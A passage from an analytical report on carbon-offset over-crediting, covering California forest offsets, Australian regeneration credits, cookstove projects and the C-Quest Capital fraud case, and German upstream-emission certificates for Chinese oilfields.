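Good management can raise C − T but doesn't affect T − A, which depends on rainfall, soil and species. T − A averages zero across the region, but owners for whom it is positive have far more reason to enrol, as with the landfills credited at a national average.

Developers may seek out such land deliberately. Mark Trexler, a former offset developer, told ProPublica (2021) that people who write offset rules forget "there are 1,000 smart people next door that will try to game them". But the same land would tend to be enrolled if every owner just asked a consultant how many credits their forest would earn, and enrolled if the number was attractive.

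### The estimate for California, and the regulator's reply

*Systematic over-crediting of forest offsets* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), a study led by the non-profit CarbonPlan, estimates the error in what it describes as the largest forest offset programme in existence. The researchers digitised the projects' official records and calculated a new average for each project, using the same raw forest inventory data as CARB but only from forests with similar trees. In the notation above, they replaced A with an estimate of T.

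In the journal version, *Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, Badgley, Freeman and Hamman (2022) estimate the excess at 30.0 million tonnes, with a 90% interval of 20.5 to 38.6 million. The excess credits made up 29.4% of those analysed and were worth about $410 million at the time. The implied over-crediting ratio is 1/(1 − 0.294), or about 1.4.

The ratio of 1.4 is not directly comparable with the mean ratio of 4.1 for REDD+ projects, because Badgley and colleagues corrected only the benchmark. They still counted every tonne above the typical level as a real reduction, including tonnes in forests whose owners never meant to log. Stapp and colleagues examined what owners did and found little evidence that the program had changed forest management (*Little evidence of management change in California's forest offset program*, 2023). If they are right, the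 full ratio is higher than 1.4.

In an exchange published by ProPublica, CARB objected that the CarbonPlan team had judged the programme by its own definition of additionality. The California Air Resources Board (2021) maintains that its credits are additional to a conservative business-as-usual scenario. The objection has some merit, because T is another average and a particular owner of coastal forest might well have logged below 600 tonnes, in which case the programme prevented some real emissions. But that possibility does not make 400 tonnes a good estimate of what would have remained. The figure is low because half of the region is dry, which has no bearing on how a coastal owner manages timber.

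Supporters also argue that the rules are cautious in other ways. The Climate Trust's *CARB forest offset crediting is conservative* (2022) reports from a CARB workshop that credits cover only a subset of a project's total greenhouse gas benefit, and that projects probably contribute too many credits to the reserve against wildfire. The Climate Trust has an interest in offsets. Such caution could make up for some of the excess credits, but it applies to all projects, while the error in the average depends on where a forest is. Dense forests would therefore still receive too many credits relative to other projects.

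CARB has begun to revise its rules. The Clean Air Task Force (CATF, 2025) rated the 100-year monitoring period as robust but the procedure for assessing risks to the stored carbon as weak, and expected an update of the forest protocol. CARB then proposed broader amendments to the trading system in 2026. New Forests (2026), a forest investor, described their aim as regulatory certainty and administrative efficiency, which doesn't suggest a new way of calculating averages. The California Forest Carbon Coalition (2026), an industry group, was still commenting on modifications in May.

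A 2025 law, AB 1207, may matter more because it brings offsets inside the state's allowance budget, as CFCC notes, so each credit a plant uses replaces an allowance. If the cap is 100 million tonnes and plants use 4 million credits, the old rules let them emit 104 million tonnes, on the assumption that forests had saved 4 million. Under the new rules, the state issues 96 million allowances, and total emissions stay at 100 million even if all the credits are worthless. Bad credits would still waste money and reward the wrong landowners.

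### Australia's modelled regrowth

Australia's scheme credits landholders for "human-induced regeneration" of native forest. Landholders change how they manage the land, mostly by reducing grazing by livestock and feral animals, so that trees can grow from seeds and roots already in the ground. The government closed the method to new projects in 2023, but existing ones still earn credits. These projects have received more than 60 million credits and supplied about 40% of those issued in Australia last year, according to The Point's *Phantom forests and a carbon price that isn’t* (2026).

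Nobody has to measure the trees in order to calculate the credits. The landholder maps the area where forest should regrow and runs the government's Full Carbon Accounting Model, which multiplies the area by an estimate of growth per hectare. Under average climate conditions, a recent calibration of the model gives

above-ground biomass after *a* years = M × e^(−23.81/a)

M is the most biomass the site could hold under native vegetation, which the model estimates from a map. The formula yields about 9% of M after 10 years and 30% after 20. Apart from the map, the only input is the date when regrowth supposedly began. A paddock where no trees had grown would get the same estimate as its neighbour until a later check removed it from the credited area or paused its growth in the model.

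The government chose a model to keep costs low for landholders and added eligibility rules to limit the risk. One rule requires that grazing, clearing or weeds have kept the land from becoming forest for at least ten years. These rules matter because the model's growth curve starts from nearly bare land.

In *Non-compliance and under-performance in Australian human-induced regeneration projects*, Macintosh, Evans and colleagues argue that most of the land does not fit this description. Most projects are in dry rangelands that were never comprehensively cleared and already have mature trees. Tree cover there rises in wet years and falls in droughts, so a project that starts before a run of wet years may appear to succeed whatever the landholder does about grazing.

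The team first tested this on 182 projects that had received 27.4 million credits by mid-2022, using the government's own satellite maps of woody vegetation. Since the projects had registered, forest had expanded by 3.6% of the credited area and sparser woodland had shrunk by 2.8%, so total woody cover had grown by only 0.8%. The changes largely tracked those in strips of land 3 kilometres wide around the projects. The 143 projects where woody cover had declined or barely changed had earned 22.9 million of the credits.

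The follow-up looked at 116 older projects with a different satellite dataset. Macintosh and colleagues divided the credited land into 35,362 cells of up to 100 hectares and applied four tests:

- Only 5% of cells were on land that vegetation maps show as previously cleared.
- 71% had been free of forest, as they should have been, in the years before the project.
- 55% had either reached 7.5% canopy cover by 2023 or gained at least 5 percentage points.
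- Compared with matched land nearby, canopy cover grew faster in 49 projects and more slowly in 36, with no significant difference in the other 31.

The last test is the most informative, because it comes closest to estimating the counterfactual. It found a small but statistically significant gain, averaged over all projects. This suggests that the projects had some effect, but far less than new forest across the whole credited area.

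The other tests are less conclusive. The 5% figure depends on reading the rules as covering only cleared land. The official explanatory statement supports that reading in several places, but the maps do not record lighter clearing, such as thinning. The third test covers only two of the three ways to pass the regulator's check. The other way is to show that the land has enough young trees to eventually form a forest, and some of the 45% of cells that failed may have qualified this way.

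### The regulator's defence

Official reviewers have reached much more favourable conclusions. In 2022 a review led by Ian Chubb, a former chief scientist of Australia, found the regeneration method sound. In 2024 the national audit office found the administration of the credit scheme "largely effective". The Clean Energy Regulator, which issues the credits, has told journalists that an estimate that 70% to 80% of regeneration credits have low integrity is "completely untrue". It also warned that a flush of green leaves after rain can look like forest in satellite images.

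The most detailed defence is a series of reviews that the regulator commissioned. Brack (2026), in *Gateway Regeneration Checks for Human Induced Regeneration projects*, brings the number of projects reviewed to 95, all of which had passed their five- or ten-year checks. Independent foresters and ecologists had measured canopy along almost 500 field transects according to the summary, or about 600 according to the conclusions. Brack concludes that forest cover is increasing and that the regulator's checks provide strong assurance.

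Brack's main criticism of the satellite studies is that national maps miss thin canopy. On land that the government map classes as non-woody, field teams found an average canopy cover of 13% in Queensland, 14% in New South Wales and 12% in Western Australia. The dataset behind the 116-project study also underestimated cover, showing 0% to 1% at many points where the field teams measured 10% to 20%.

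This is a serious problem for any claim about how much canopy a project has, including claims based on the 7.5% threshold in the third test. It matters less for the comparisons with neighbouring land, because the same map would miss thin canopy on both sides of the boundary. Brack argues that the government map is too crude to detect change, which would weaken the study of 182 projects, but also finds that readings in the dataset behind the later study rise with measured canopy, though the relationship is weak.

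The field measurements cannot show whether the 13% canopy on supposedly bare land is recent regrowth that the satellite missed or old trees that it had always missed. If the trees are old, the land was not nearly bare at the start, and the model has credited growth from the wrong starting point. Repeated measurements of the same plots, inside and outside the projects, would distinguish the two, but the reviews mostly compare field measurements with maps, and the underlying data are confidential. The regulator published a further defence of the method in February 2025, and Macintosh, Evans and colleagues (2025) responded within weeks with questions about it.

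### The "invisible forests" study

*Phantom Forests and the Safeguard Mechanism*, the newest study, came out in November 2026 and uses sharper images. The Point, an opinion outlet run by the Australia Institute, a think tank, attributes it to eight researchers at the Australian National University, the University of New South Wales, Oxford, Erasmus University, Haizea Analytics and the Centre for Environment & Integrity. Haizea built the software behind the 182-project study, so the new study is probably not a fully independent check. It became known through *'Invisible forests'*, a press release from the Australian Conservation Foundation, a campaign group that did not do the research. In the release, the foundation calls the credits a "scam" and demands a ban on coal and gas companies using them to comply with climate law.

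Across 50 projects, forest cover in the credited areas rose by six percentage points, and cover on neighbouring land rose by about half as much. Forest covered 37% of the credited areas in 2025, but the researchers calculate that it should have covered all of them, given the number of credits issued. Five researchers each examined 3,000 squares of imagery and saw a decline, no change or only a slight gain in 84% of cases.

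These results address much of the complaint about coarse maps, and they agree with the earlier studies in finding a small gain beyond the change on neighbouring land. The 84% figure is less persuasive than it sounds because it groups slight growth with no growth, and slight growth is what one would expect from young trees in a dry place. The gap between 37% and 100% is harder to explain away. An empirical relationship that the government used in setting its rules implies that regrowth should count as forest once it has stored 13 to 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare. The projects in Brack's reviews were accumulating 1.2 to 1.4 tonnes per hectare a year on paper. At that rate, they would reach 13 tonnes in about 9 to 11 years and 20 tonnes in about 14 to 17.

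The researchers argue that the record is hard to explain without serious maladministration by the regulator. This remains an allegation, and the regulator's own reviewers reject its premise.

The model generates credits before the trees are checked, and the checks come about every five years. Dean Smeulders, a spokesman for the regulator, left out this order when he told a Senate inquiry in October that "if the trees don't grow, the credits are not issued" (The Queenslander, *‘Forests on the moon’*, 2026). For older projects, the final test comes at least 15 years after registration and requires 20% canopy cover on 90% of small plots. A project registered in 2015 can therefore earn credits until about 2030 before it has to show that it has grown a forest. The regulator can remove failing land earlier, along with the credits it has earned. In the ten projects that Brack reviewed most recently,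 landholders removed an average of 5% of the credited area.

The inquiry was examining a bill that would let the environment minister stop projects from earning credits under flawed methods. Andrew Macintosh told the inquiry that some projects were the equivalent of trying to regrow forests on the moon. Karen Hussey, who chairs the committee that reviews crediting methods, supported the reforms but wanted the new power kept as a last resort because it could frighten investors. The Climate Change Authority's *2026 Review of the Carbon Credits (Carbon Farming Initiative) Act 2011* (2026) had called the scheme "fundamentally sound". Its recommendations concern how long carbon must stay stored, transparency, public benefits and the development of new methods, so the verdict is weak evidence of whether the regeneration projects grew trees.

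### Who enrols

California could reduce its error by using narrower averages, as Badgley and colleagues did, but the narrower an average is, the fewer inventory plots it relies on and the less precise it becomes. Narrower averages also do not address a second kind of selection, which depends on what it costs a landholder to take part.

Suppose a model credits every hectare of grazing land with storing 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide if the cattle are removed. The true figure is 30 tonnes on cleared pasture and 10 on uncleared rangeland, so the model is right on average if there are equal areas of each. At A$38 a tonne, roughly the current Australian price, either owner would be paid A$760 per hectare. Giving up grazing costs A$900 per hectare on the productive pasture and A$100 on the rangeland. Only the rangeland owner enrols, so buyers receive 20 credits for every 10 tonnes stored.

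If the model were accurate for each property, the pasture owner would receive A$1,140 and would enrol too. Crediting both properties at the average overpays for the rangeland and keeps out the land that would have stored the most carbon. The real costs and growth rates are uncertain, but dry rangeland is cheap and its owners give up little income by enrolling, which may help explain why so many projects are there. A verifier would have to approve the rangeland project because its owner has mapped the boundary correctly, removed the cattle and run the required model.

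## Cookstove credits and the C-Quest Capital case

A cookstove credit is calculated from several smaller estimates, most of which the developer collects or chooses, whereas a forest credit depends mostly on one baseline.

According to *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024), roughly 2.4 billion people cook with smoky solid fuels or kerosene, which contributes to 2 to 3 million early deaths a year. Most credited projects replace an open fire or a crude stove with a better wood stove. The new stove should burn less wood, but it usually still makes too much smoke to improve health much. By May 2023, registries had issued about 78.9 million cookstove credits.

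### How the terms multiply

For a wood stove, the calculation is roughly this:

credits = stoves in use × wood saved per stove × share of that wood not regrown × emission factor

The third term accounts for the carbon dioxide that trees absorb as they regrow. If a village burns only as much wood as the surrounding land regrows each year, burning less does little for the climate. Developers therefore earn credits only for the fraction of non-renewable biomass, the share of the wood that does not grow back.

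Suppose the company in the earlier example, which put stoves in 50,000 rural homes, reports that 90% of the stoves are in use. It also reports that a household now burns 1.0 tonne of firewood a year, down from the 2.5 tonnes found in its survey. An evaluator finds that 60% of the stoves are in use and that a household used to burn 2.0 tonnes. The evaluator also has a lower estimate of the share of wood that does not grow back.

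| Term | Developer | Evaluator | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoves in use | 45,000 | 30,000 | 1.5 |
| Wood saved per stove, tonnes a year | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Share not regrown | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of wood | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1 |
| **Credits a year** | **94,500** | **21,000** | **4.5** |

None of the developer's figures looks absurd by itself, but together they overstate the result by a factor of 4.5 (1.5 × 1.5 × 2). Subtraction again magnifies the error in the baseline, so a survey figure that was 25% too high made the saving 50% too high.

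Some methodologies skip the weighing and calculate the saving from the stoves' efficiency, which is the share of the fire's heat that reaches the pot. If a household needs the same heat as before, then

wood saved = wood burned before × (1 − old efficiency ÷ new efficiency)

Replacing an open fire that is 10% efficient with a stove that is 30% efficient cuts fuel use by 67%. If the fire was really 15% efficient, the saving falls to 50%, and if the new stove is also only 25% efficient in a real kitchen, it falls to 40%. Both errors were common. The default efficiency values for old stoves were lower than those in the literature, and developers tested new stoves in laboratories, where they perform better than in homes.

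An auditor can count working stoves by visiting homes. The amount of wood saved is harder to check because it depends on how much households would have burned without the stoves. The share of wood that does not grow back is also harder to check because it comes from a model of the whole landscape.

### Fifty-one projects recalculated

Gill-Wiehl and colleagues examined five methodologies from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) and Gold Standard, a standard body that competes with Verra. They took the 15 countries with the most cookstove credits, picked the largest projects under each methodology, and added ten smaller ones at random. They kept only projects whose credit calculations they could reproduce exactly. The sample had 51 projects in 25 countries and covered 40% of the credits issued under the five methodologies.

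It then replaced the developers' inputs with values from published research. For the most uncertain inputs, it drew values from a plausible range 10,000 times. The projects had received 26.7 million credits, and the recalculation supported about 2.9 million. The over-crediting ratio is 9.2, with a 95% interval of 7.0 to 11.5.

The study also reports that the average project was over-credited 27.6 times. Both figures can be correct because a few projects with almost no supported reductions can dominate an average of ratios. If two projects receive 100 credits each and the evidence supports 50 for one and 2 for the other, their ratios are 2 and 50, which average 26. Together they receive 200 credits for 52 tonnes of supported reductions, a ratio of 3.8. As with the forest projects, the aggregate figure is the better guide to the market as a whole.

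To find out which inputs mattered most, the team corrected them one at a time.

| Input corrected on its own | Over-crediting ratio |
|---|---|
| Share of wood not regrown | 1.7 |
| Firewood needed to make charcoal | 1.5 |
| Fuel consumption | 1.4 |
| Share of stoves in use | 1.4 |
| Share of meals cooked on the new stove | 1.4 |
| Continued use of the old stove | 1.1 |
| Extra cooking once a household has a better stove | 1.0 |
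| Emission factors | 0.6 |

The last ratio is below 1 because the emission factors were set so that developers received too few credits. An early agreement had barred the CDM from crediting reduced deforestation, so its stove methodologies calculate the baseline as if households would otherwise have burned fossil fuel, which lowers it.

The ratios in the table multiply to only about 4.6, half the overall figure, so the errors probably reinforce each other within projects. A household that burned less wood than claimed and also kept using its old fire may have saved almost nothing.

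Project developers reported much higher stove use than field research has found. They reported that 86% of stoves were in use, compared with an average of 58% in the literature, and that households using the stoves cooked 98% of their meals on them, compared with an average of 52%. They also reported that households cooked 2% of meals on the old stove alongside the new one, compared with 68% in the literature.

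Much of this could happen without anyone lying. In one CDM methodology, the default survey question is whether the household used the new stove in the past week or month. A yes counts as full use for the crediting period of one or two years, with a discount if the household also reports using its old stove. The interviewer works for the company that provided the stove, so the household may well say yes out of politeness. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues cite evidence that such answers can inflate reported use by up to two times.

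Politeness is a less plausible explanation for the high figures projects used for the share of wood not regrown. Published estimates had been available for eight years, and every project used a higher figure, three times as high on average, which rules out random error. But many of the high figures were official defaults or came from an official CDM tool, so developers could choose them without breaking a rule or hiding anything. Some projects also kept records of fuel purchases but did not use them in their calculations.

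### How far to trust the 9.2

The study's main weakness is that it replaces a project's own survey results with averages from elsewhere, so it marks down even a developer whose customers use their stoves every day. The result is stronger evidence about the market than about any particular project. The ranges for single types of project are very wide. For firewood stoves under the CDM's AMS-II-G methodology, the ratio is 23.5, with an interval from 0 to 49.3.

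However, the team made little or no correction for leakage or for stoves that households would have bought anyway. Correcting fully for either would probably raise the ratio.

Gold Standard's methodology for stoves with metered fuel use or fuel sales records has the lowest ratio, 1.5. It makes sense that measuring fuel in every home is more accurate than asking about it, but this estimate is weak. It covers three projects, all using wood pellets, and none had earned credits when the team chose its sample. The team relied partly on the developers' own forecasts and did not correct the metered usage.

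A later synthesis, *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, estimates that cookstove projects achieved 10.8% of the reductions credited, which means credited reductions were about 9.3 times those achieved. This estimate provides little independent confirmation of the findings of Gill-Wiehl and colleagues, because 51 of its 52 projects come from their study. The other comes from a randomised trial in India by Aung and colleagues, who gave new stoves to 96 of 187 households and found no statistically significant difference in firewood use between the two groups. Because households are assigned stoves at random, a trial like this estimates the counterfactual directly.

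Four stove specialists replied to the study in February 2024 in *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting* (Roth, Masera and colleagues, 2024). They agreed that many projects were over-crediting and that the methodologies urgently needed improvement. Their agreement carries some weight because Masera had co-written the research on wood regrowth that the study used. They objected to the remedy proposed by Gill-Wiehl and colleagues, who want carbon money to go only to stoves that meet the World Health Organization's definition of clean, such as those burning gas or ethanol. Families have to keep buying fuel for many of these stoves, and the poorest, who gather wood for free, may not be able to afford it. This is a serious objection to restricting the funding, but it does not justify crediting wood stoves with more tonnes than they save.

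Some rules had already changed by the time the study appeared. In 2022 a CDM panel recommended raising the default efficiency of an open fire from 10% to 15%. It also cut the amount of firewood assumed to make a tonne of charcoal from six tonnes to four. The old CDM defaults for wood regrowth had expired, and developers could now either assume that 30% of the wood does not grow back, which few did, or calculate their own figure with the CDM tool. Gold Standard had limited the usage rates that developers could claim from surveys since 2017, and it released the metered methodology in 2021. Most credits on the market still came from older versions of the rules.

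### The alleged falsification at C-Quest Capital

All the overstatement described so far can occur with truthful paperwork. US authorities allege that paperwork was falsified at C-Quest Capital, a company in Washington, DC, that was among the world's largest developers of cookstove projects. Kenneth Newcombe founded it in 2008 and ran it until early 2024. He had earlier set up a carbon fund at the World Bank, and he sat on Verra's board until the end of 2023.

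On October 2, 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York unsealed an indictment of Newcombe and Tridip Goswami, who had led the company's carbon accounting team. The office's summary, *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*, describes alleged manipulation of two terms in the formula.

One was the amount of fuel saved. In August 2021, the company received survey results for two projects in Malawi and two in Zambia. Goswami allegedly told Newcombe and Jason Steele, the chief operating officer, that the results implied only about half the expected emission reductions. Newcombe allegedly called this a "disaster for us". After the three discussed what to do, Goswami allegedly wrote that the only option left was to "revise" the results. Prosecutors say the three agreed to change the data and to have someone outside the company fill in survey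 forms to match.

The other was the number of stoves in use. Newcombe had pushed for rapid growth from about 2020, and according to prosecutors, some of the company's partners installed stoves badly, in the wrong places or not at all. Employees allegedly rebuilt missing or broken stoves in the survey samples, then reported them as operational. Developers extrapolate from the sample, so if a survey of 200 homes represents 50,000 stoves, each rebuilt stove adds 250 to the total.

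The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets and treats carbon credits as a commodity, sued Newcombe on the same day. Its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) also describes a project that the company was preparing for listing in September 2022. Newcombe allegedly found the calculated reductions too low and gave an employee a higher target for credits per household. The employee allegedly replied that reaching it would mean altering the data, and staff then did so, a practice they allegedly called "managing" the data. Newcombe later signed a statement that the project's information was accurate.

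The company sent its reports to the verifiers and to Verra, which the complaint calls the Carbon Credit Registry. The verifiers passed information on to Verra, which published it and issued the credits. The complaint says the verifiers received false information and does not accuse them of taking part. They might have missed the alleged changes, because a verifier who visited a sampled home after the repair would have found a working stove, and checking the arithmetic would not necessarily have exposed an invented survey form.

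The CFTC alleges that others at C-Quest discovered the fraud and confronted Newcombe, who denied or minimised any involvement. Newcombe left in February 2024, and the company took its findings to US authorities and Verra. Prosecutors confirm that they had not known of the misconduct before then. In June 2024, Verra announced that it would suspend and review 27 C-Quest projects.

### Settlements, charges and the state of the cases

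C-Quest Capital avoided criminal prosecution because it had reported itself, cooperated, dismissed the employees involved and agreed to cancel credits. In a settlement with the CFTC, it admitted obtaining millions more credits than it was entitled to and agreed to pay a $1 million penalty. The Securities and Exchange Commission also settled with the company but imposed no civil penalty, according to the law firm Bracewell in *CFTC DOJ and SEC Announce Landmark Prosecutions Alleging Fraud* (2025).

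Steele pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, commodities fraud and securities fraud, admitted the CFTC's findings and is cooperating with the government.

Newcombe and Goswami each face two counts of wire fraud or conspiracy to commit it, and two more for commodities fraud. Newcombe also faces two counts for securities fraud. Prosecutors allege that he and others used the false figures to persuade an investor to commit up to $250 million, including more than $16 million for some of Newcombe's own shares.

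Newcombe denies the charges, the trade publication OPIS reported in *US Attorneys Unseal Criminal Fraud Charges Against Former CQC Executives*. When the company first made its accusations public, he called them part of an investor's plot to seize control, according to Carbon Pulse's *Former CQC boss Newcombe denies wrongdoing allegations* (2024). The investor, Vision Ridge Partners, did end up with much of the business. C-Quest filed for bankruptcy in February 2025, and a new company controlled by Vision Ridge's founder took over 1.5 million of its stoves, according to *C-Quest files for bankruptcy* on REDD-Monitor, a blog critical of carbon trading. This gives the investor a possible motive, but it does not explain why Steele would plead guilty. The guilty plea and the company's admissions are good evidence that somebody falsified data, but they do not establish what Newcombe or Goswami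 knew or did.

No court appears to have decided that question. The Climate Litigation Database listed no entries after the indictment in *United States v. Newcombe* as of August 2026, and none after the complaint in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Newcombe* as of July 2026.

### Five million cancelled credits

Keating reports in *Verra cancels five million 'overissued' cookstove credits listed by C-Quest Capital* that Verra cancelled millions of C-Quest's credits shortly after the charges became public. By then, Verra had finished reviewing 22 of 26 projects (one of the original 27 turned out not to be registered) and found that it had issued 5,004,915 too many credits. C-Quest asked Verra to cancel the same number. The other four projects, in Mexico and Guatemala, were still under review.

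Verra had issued about 15.8 million credits to the 22 projects, so the excess was just under a third of the total. Two large projects in Malawi accounted for two-thirds of the excess. Verra lowered their emission reductions to 53% and 54% of the original claims. Those figures are close to the "half" that Goswami allegedly reported in 2021, although Verra's list does not identify the projects in the indictment.

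These totals imply an over-crediting ratio of 15.8/10.8, or about 1.5, far below the 9.2 that Gill-Wiehl and colleagues estimate for cookstove projects in general. Verra compared the credits issued with the number C-Quest should have received under the existing rules, whereas the researchers compared credits with the tonnes they estimated the stoves had saved. C-Quest's projects may also have differed from those in the study. Even so, the comparison suggests that the rules can inflate credits more than the alleged fraud did, and the remaining 10.8 million credits may still greatly overstate the benefit. Washington Post reporters who visited hundreds of homes that had received C-Quest stoves struggled to find anyone still using one, according to REDD-Monitor.

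Over-crediting also affects the remedy, because cancelling five million credits makes up for five million missing tonnes only if each cancelled credit represented a real tonne. If they were ordinary cookstove credits, over-credited by a factor of 9.2, the cancellation made up for about 540,000 tonnes.

### The first Article 6.4 credits

The UN's new crediting mechanism under Article 6.4 was supposed to have stronger safeguards than earlier offset systems. The Berkeley Carbon Trading Project had warned its designers about cookstove credits by submitting *Cooking the books* (2023), the preprint of the study by Gill-Wiehl and colleagues, in response to a UN call for input.

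In February 2026, a cookstove project in Myanmar coordinated by the Climate Change Center, a South Korean non-profit, became the first to receive credits under the Paris Agreement's carbon crediting mechanism. Das (2026) reports in *First UN carbon credits under Paris Agreement face scrutiny* that in June, campaign groups including the Global Forest Coalition, the Myanmar Policy Institute and Plan 1.5 alleged that the project may have significantly overstated its climate benefits. The groups called for a halt to issuing, transferring and using the credits.

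The groups also criticise how the project monitors and verifies its results. The Global Forest Coalition's summary, *Carbon Credits Under Fire* (2026), alleges that the project kept operating after the 2021 military coup through government institutions that the junta had taken over. Part of the controversy concerns Sagaing, a region hit by armed conflict. The conflict matters for the carbon accounting as well as for human rights, because three of the formula's inputs (stoves in use, meals cooked on them and wood burned) require data from people's homes. Interviewers and verifiers may be unable to travel safely in a war zone, and families may be reluctant to give unwelcome answers to anyone they associate with the military.

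The groups oppose carbon offsetting to varying degrees, and their claim that the credits are overstated remains an allegation. As with any other stove project, testing it would require recalculating the credits with published values for wood regrowth and sending independent observers to check which stoves are in use.

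## German fuel-sector credits for oilfield projects in China

The German scheme for oilfield projects depended partly on whether equipment was new. That is much easier to establish than what would have happened without a project, which has to be estimated for forest and cookstove credits. German authorities suspect that companies passed off existing plants as new, or broke other rules, at dozens of sites in China that private auditors had approved.

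### How an oilfield earned certificates

Companies that sell petrol and diesel in Germany must cut the emissions of their fuel by a set percentage, known as the greenhouse gas quota, for example by blending in biofuel. From 2020 they could also use upstream emission reductions (UERs), which are cuts made before crude oil reaches the refinery. UERs could cover up to 1.2 percentage points of the quota, according to *Projects in the fuel sector (UERV)*, by DEHSt, the emissions trading office of the German Environment Agency. A supplier with reference emissions of 10 million tonnes could therefore use up to 120,000 certificates, each representing one tonne. In evidence to parliament, the lawyer Altenschmidt (2024, *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung zum Antrag der Fraktion der CDU/CSU*) said that the governing parties created this option in 2018 to spare consumers some of the cost of biofuel.

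Oil wells also bring up gas, which operators often burn in a flare because collecting it is unprofitable. A typical UER project installed equipment to capture the gas and earned certificates for one year of avoided flaring. The project company had to apply before work began, a rule meant to ensure that the reductions were additional. If the equipment was already in place, the flaring had already stopped and the certificates represented no new reduction.

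A certificate went through these stages:

| Stage | Who acted | What the decision relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Validation, before the project started | Private validator | Project plan and a compulsory site visit |
| Approval | German Environment Agency | Validator's report |
| Verification, after the plant had operated | Private verifier | Monitoring data and another compulsory site visit |
| Clearance to issue certificates, within four weeks | German Environment Agency | Brief check of the verifier's report |
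| Use against the quota | Customs office | Number of certificates handed in |
| Full review, within a year of the crediting period | German Environment Agency | Documents and, if necessary, a site visit |

The project company hired the verifier. A fuel supplier could use a certificate before the agency had fully reviewed the report it was based on. The customs office had no power to check whether the emissions reduction was real, according to *Rechtsfolgen unrichtiger Upstream-Emissionsminderungsnachweise* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2024), a legal paper by the German parliament's research service.

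The agency had three employees for these projects and did not inspect the sites. Its president, Dirk Messner, told reporters that the agency lacked the capacity to review every project, according to DW's *How a Chinese firm ran a billion-euro carbon credit scam* (2024).

### The plant that was already there

DW and ZDF, two German public broadcasters, compared hundreds of audit reports with satellite images. One project, at an oilfield in Xinjiang in western China, was supposed to cut emissions by more than 120,000 tonnes. Verbio, a German biofuel producer, had bought the rights to its certificates in 2023 and resold them.

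The project documents gave September 2020 as the start of construction. A satellite image from March 2019 shows the gas tanks that the documents described as new, along with truck tracks at the loading point and a safety flare. Stefan Schreiber, a Verbio board member, said the paperwork had "looked wonderful" and is now convinced that the project was part of a fraud.

DW identified at least 16 projects that were very likely fraudulent. Almost all were existing plants submitted as new, and almost all appeared to have close links to one consultancy, Beijing Karbon, which did not reply to DW's questions.

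Other suspected irregularities were of different kinds. Heinze (2024), in *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung am 04.12.2024 zum Antrag gemäß BT-Drs. 20/13223*, another lawyer's evidence to parliament, lists four:

- no project at all, or none at the stated coordinates
- the wrong method, for example crediting gas from a gas field under rules meant for oilfields
- work that began before the agency had approved it
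- faulty documentation

Not all of these cases point to fraud. A company that starts building a week before approval breaks the rules but may still prevent flaring, and a faulty document can be an honest mistake. Heinze describes five other cases that are harder to explain innocently, in which the companies that ran the plants told the authorities they had not known about the registration.

### How many projects, and how much money

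Estimates of the scandal's size vary because they cover different things. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany suspects ‘serious environmental crime’ in Chinese CO2 reduction projects* includes ZDF's first estimate. The Bundestag's *Sogenannte Upstream Emission Reduction-Zertifikate* (2024), which contains a parliamentary question and the government's answer, gives a figure from Berlin prosecutors in the preface to the question. Table.Media's *Fraud in China* (2024) gives the agency's count of suspicious projects.

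| Figure | Source and date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 68 projects | Heinze, from the official database in April 2024 | Approved in China, out of 76 worldwide |
| 66 projects | DW, December 2024 | Approved in China |
| 45 projects | German Environment Agency, September 2024 | Under suspicion |
| 16 projects | DW, December 2024 | Probably fraudulent |
| Over €600 million | ZDF, June 2024 | Allegedly fraudulent projects |
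| €1.125 billion | Berlin prosecutors, July 2024 | Estimated damage |
| About €1 billion | DW, December 2024 | Credits from the alleged fraud |

The government rejected calculating the damage by multiplying the number of suspicious certificates by their market price, partly because the agency could still reclaim many of them or had never released them. Insurance Journal (2024) valued the certificates that the agency refused in September 2024 at €18 million, or about €84 a tonne. At that price, all 6.9 million certificates released since 2020 would be worth just under €580 million, including those under no suspicion. The estimates of around €1 billion must therefore be based on higher prices or include certificates that the agency never released.

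### What refused inspections show

The agency received its first tip, from an anonymous source, about a single project in August 2023. Satellite images proved that work on the project had started too early, and the agency cancelled the certificates. Vaguer allegations about other projects followed in October, and the sources only began to give specifics in mid-December.

The German agency had no official powers in China, so Messner wrote to a Chinese government climate centre in May 2024 to ask for help. The agency also hired the law firm Dentons, whose Chinese partner firm could examine remote sites. Based on this work, the agency classified the 45 projects as suspicious.

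The German Environment Agency's *UBA refuses to approve certificates for eight UER projects* reported the first large result in September 2024. After the agency confronted the companies behind seven projects with legal and technical inconsistencies and threatened to inspect the sites, all seven applications were withdrawn, which kept certificates for 159,574 tonnes off the market. The agency refused certificates for another 55,225 tonnes from an eighth project because satellite images and technical analysis showed that it had started too early.

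The agency had asked for permission to visit these eight projects and 13 others. It received unrestricted consent for only five of the 21. Messner called refusal a "very strong indication" that a company would not meet its obligations or lacked the control over its project that the rules required.

A project company may also have an innocent reason for refusing a site visit. The oilfield's owner may not want foreign lawyers on the site, even if the project company would allow them. If half of all project companies are dishonest, and 90% of dishonest companies and 50% of honest ones would refuse a visit, a refusal raises the probability of dishonesty from 50% to only 64%. If just 10% of honest companies would refuse, the probability rises to 90%.

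The seven withdrawals are stronger evidence than a refusal alone because the companies gave up certificates worth about €13 million, at €84 a tonne. An honest company with access to its plant would have had good reason to arrange the visit. If a company had no access, it could not show that it controlled the project, so the agency had grounds to withhold certificates whether or not anyone had lied.

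Proving that earlier certificates were wrong is harder. Messner concluded that satellite images and paper reviews are often not enough to uncover and prove abuse. An image can show when a tank was built, but it may not show who controls the plant or whether its technical data are plausible, and the agency had doubts about both.

### The auditors and the investigation

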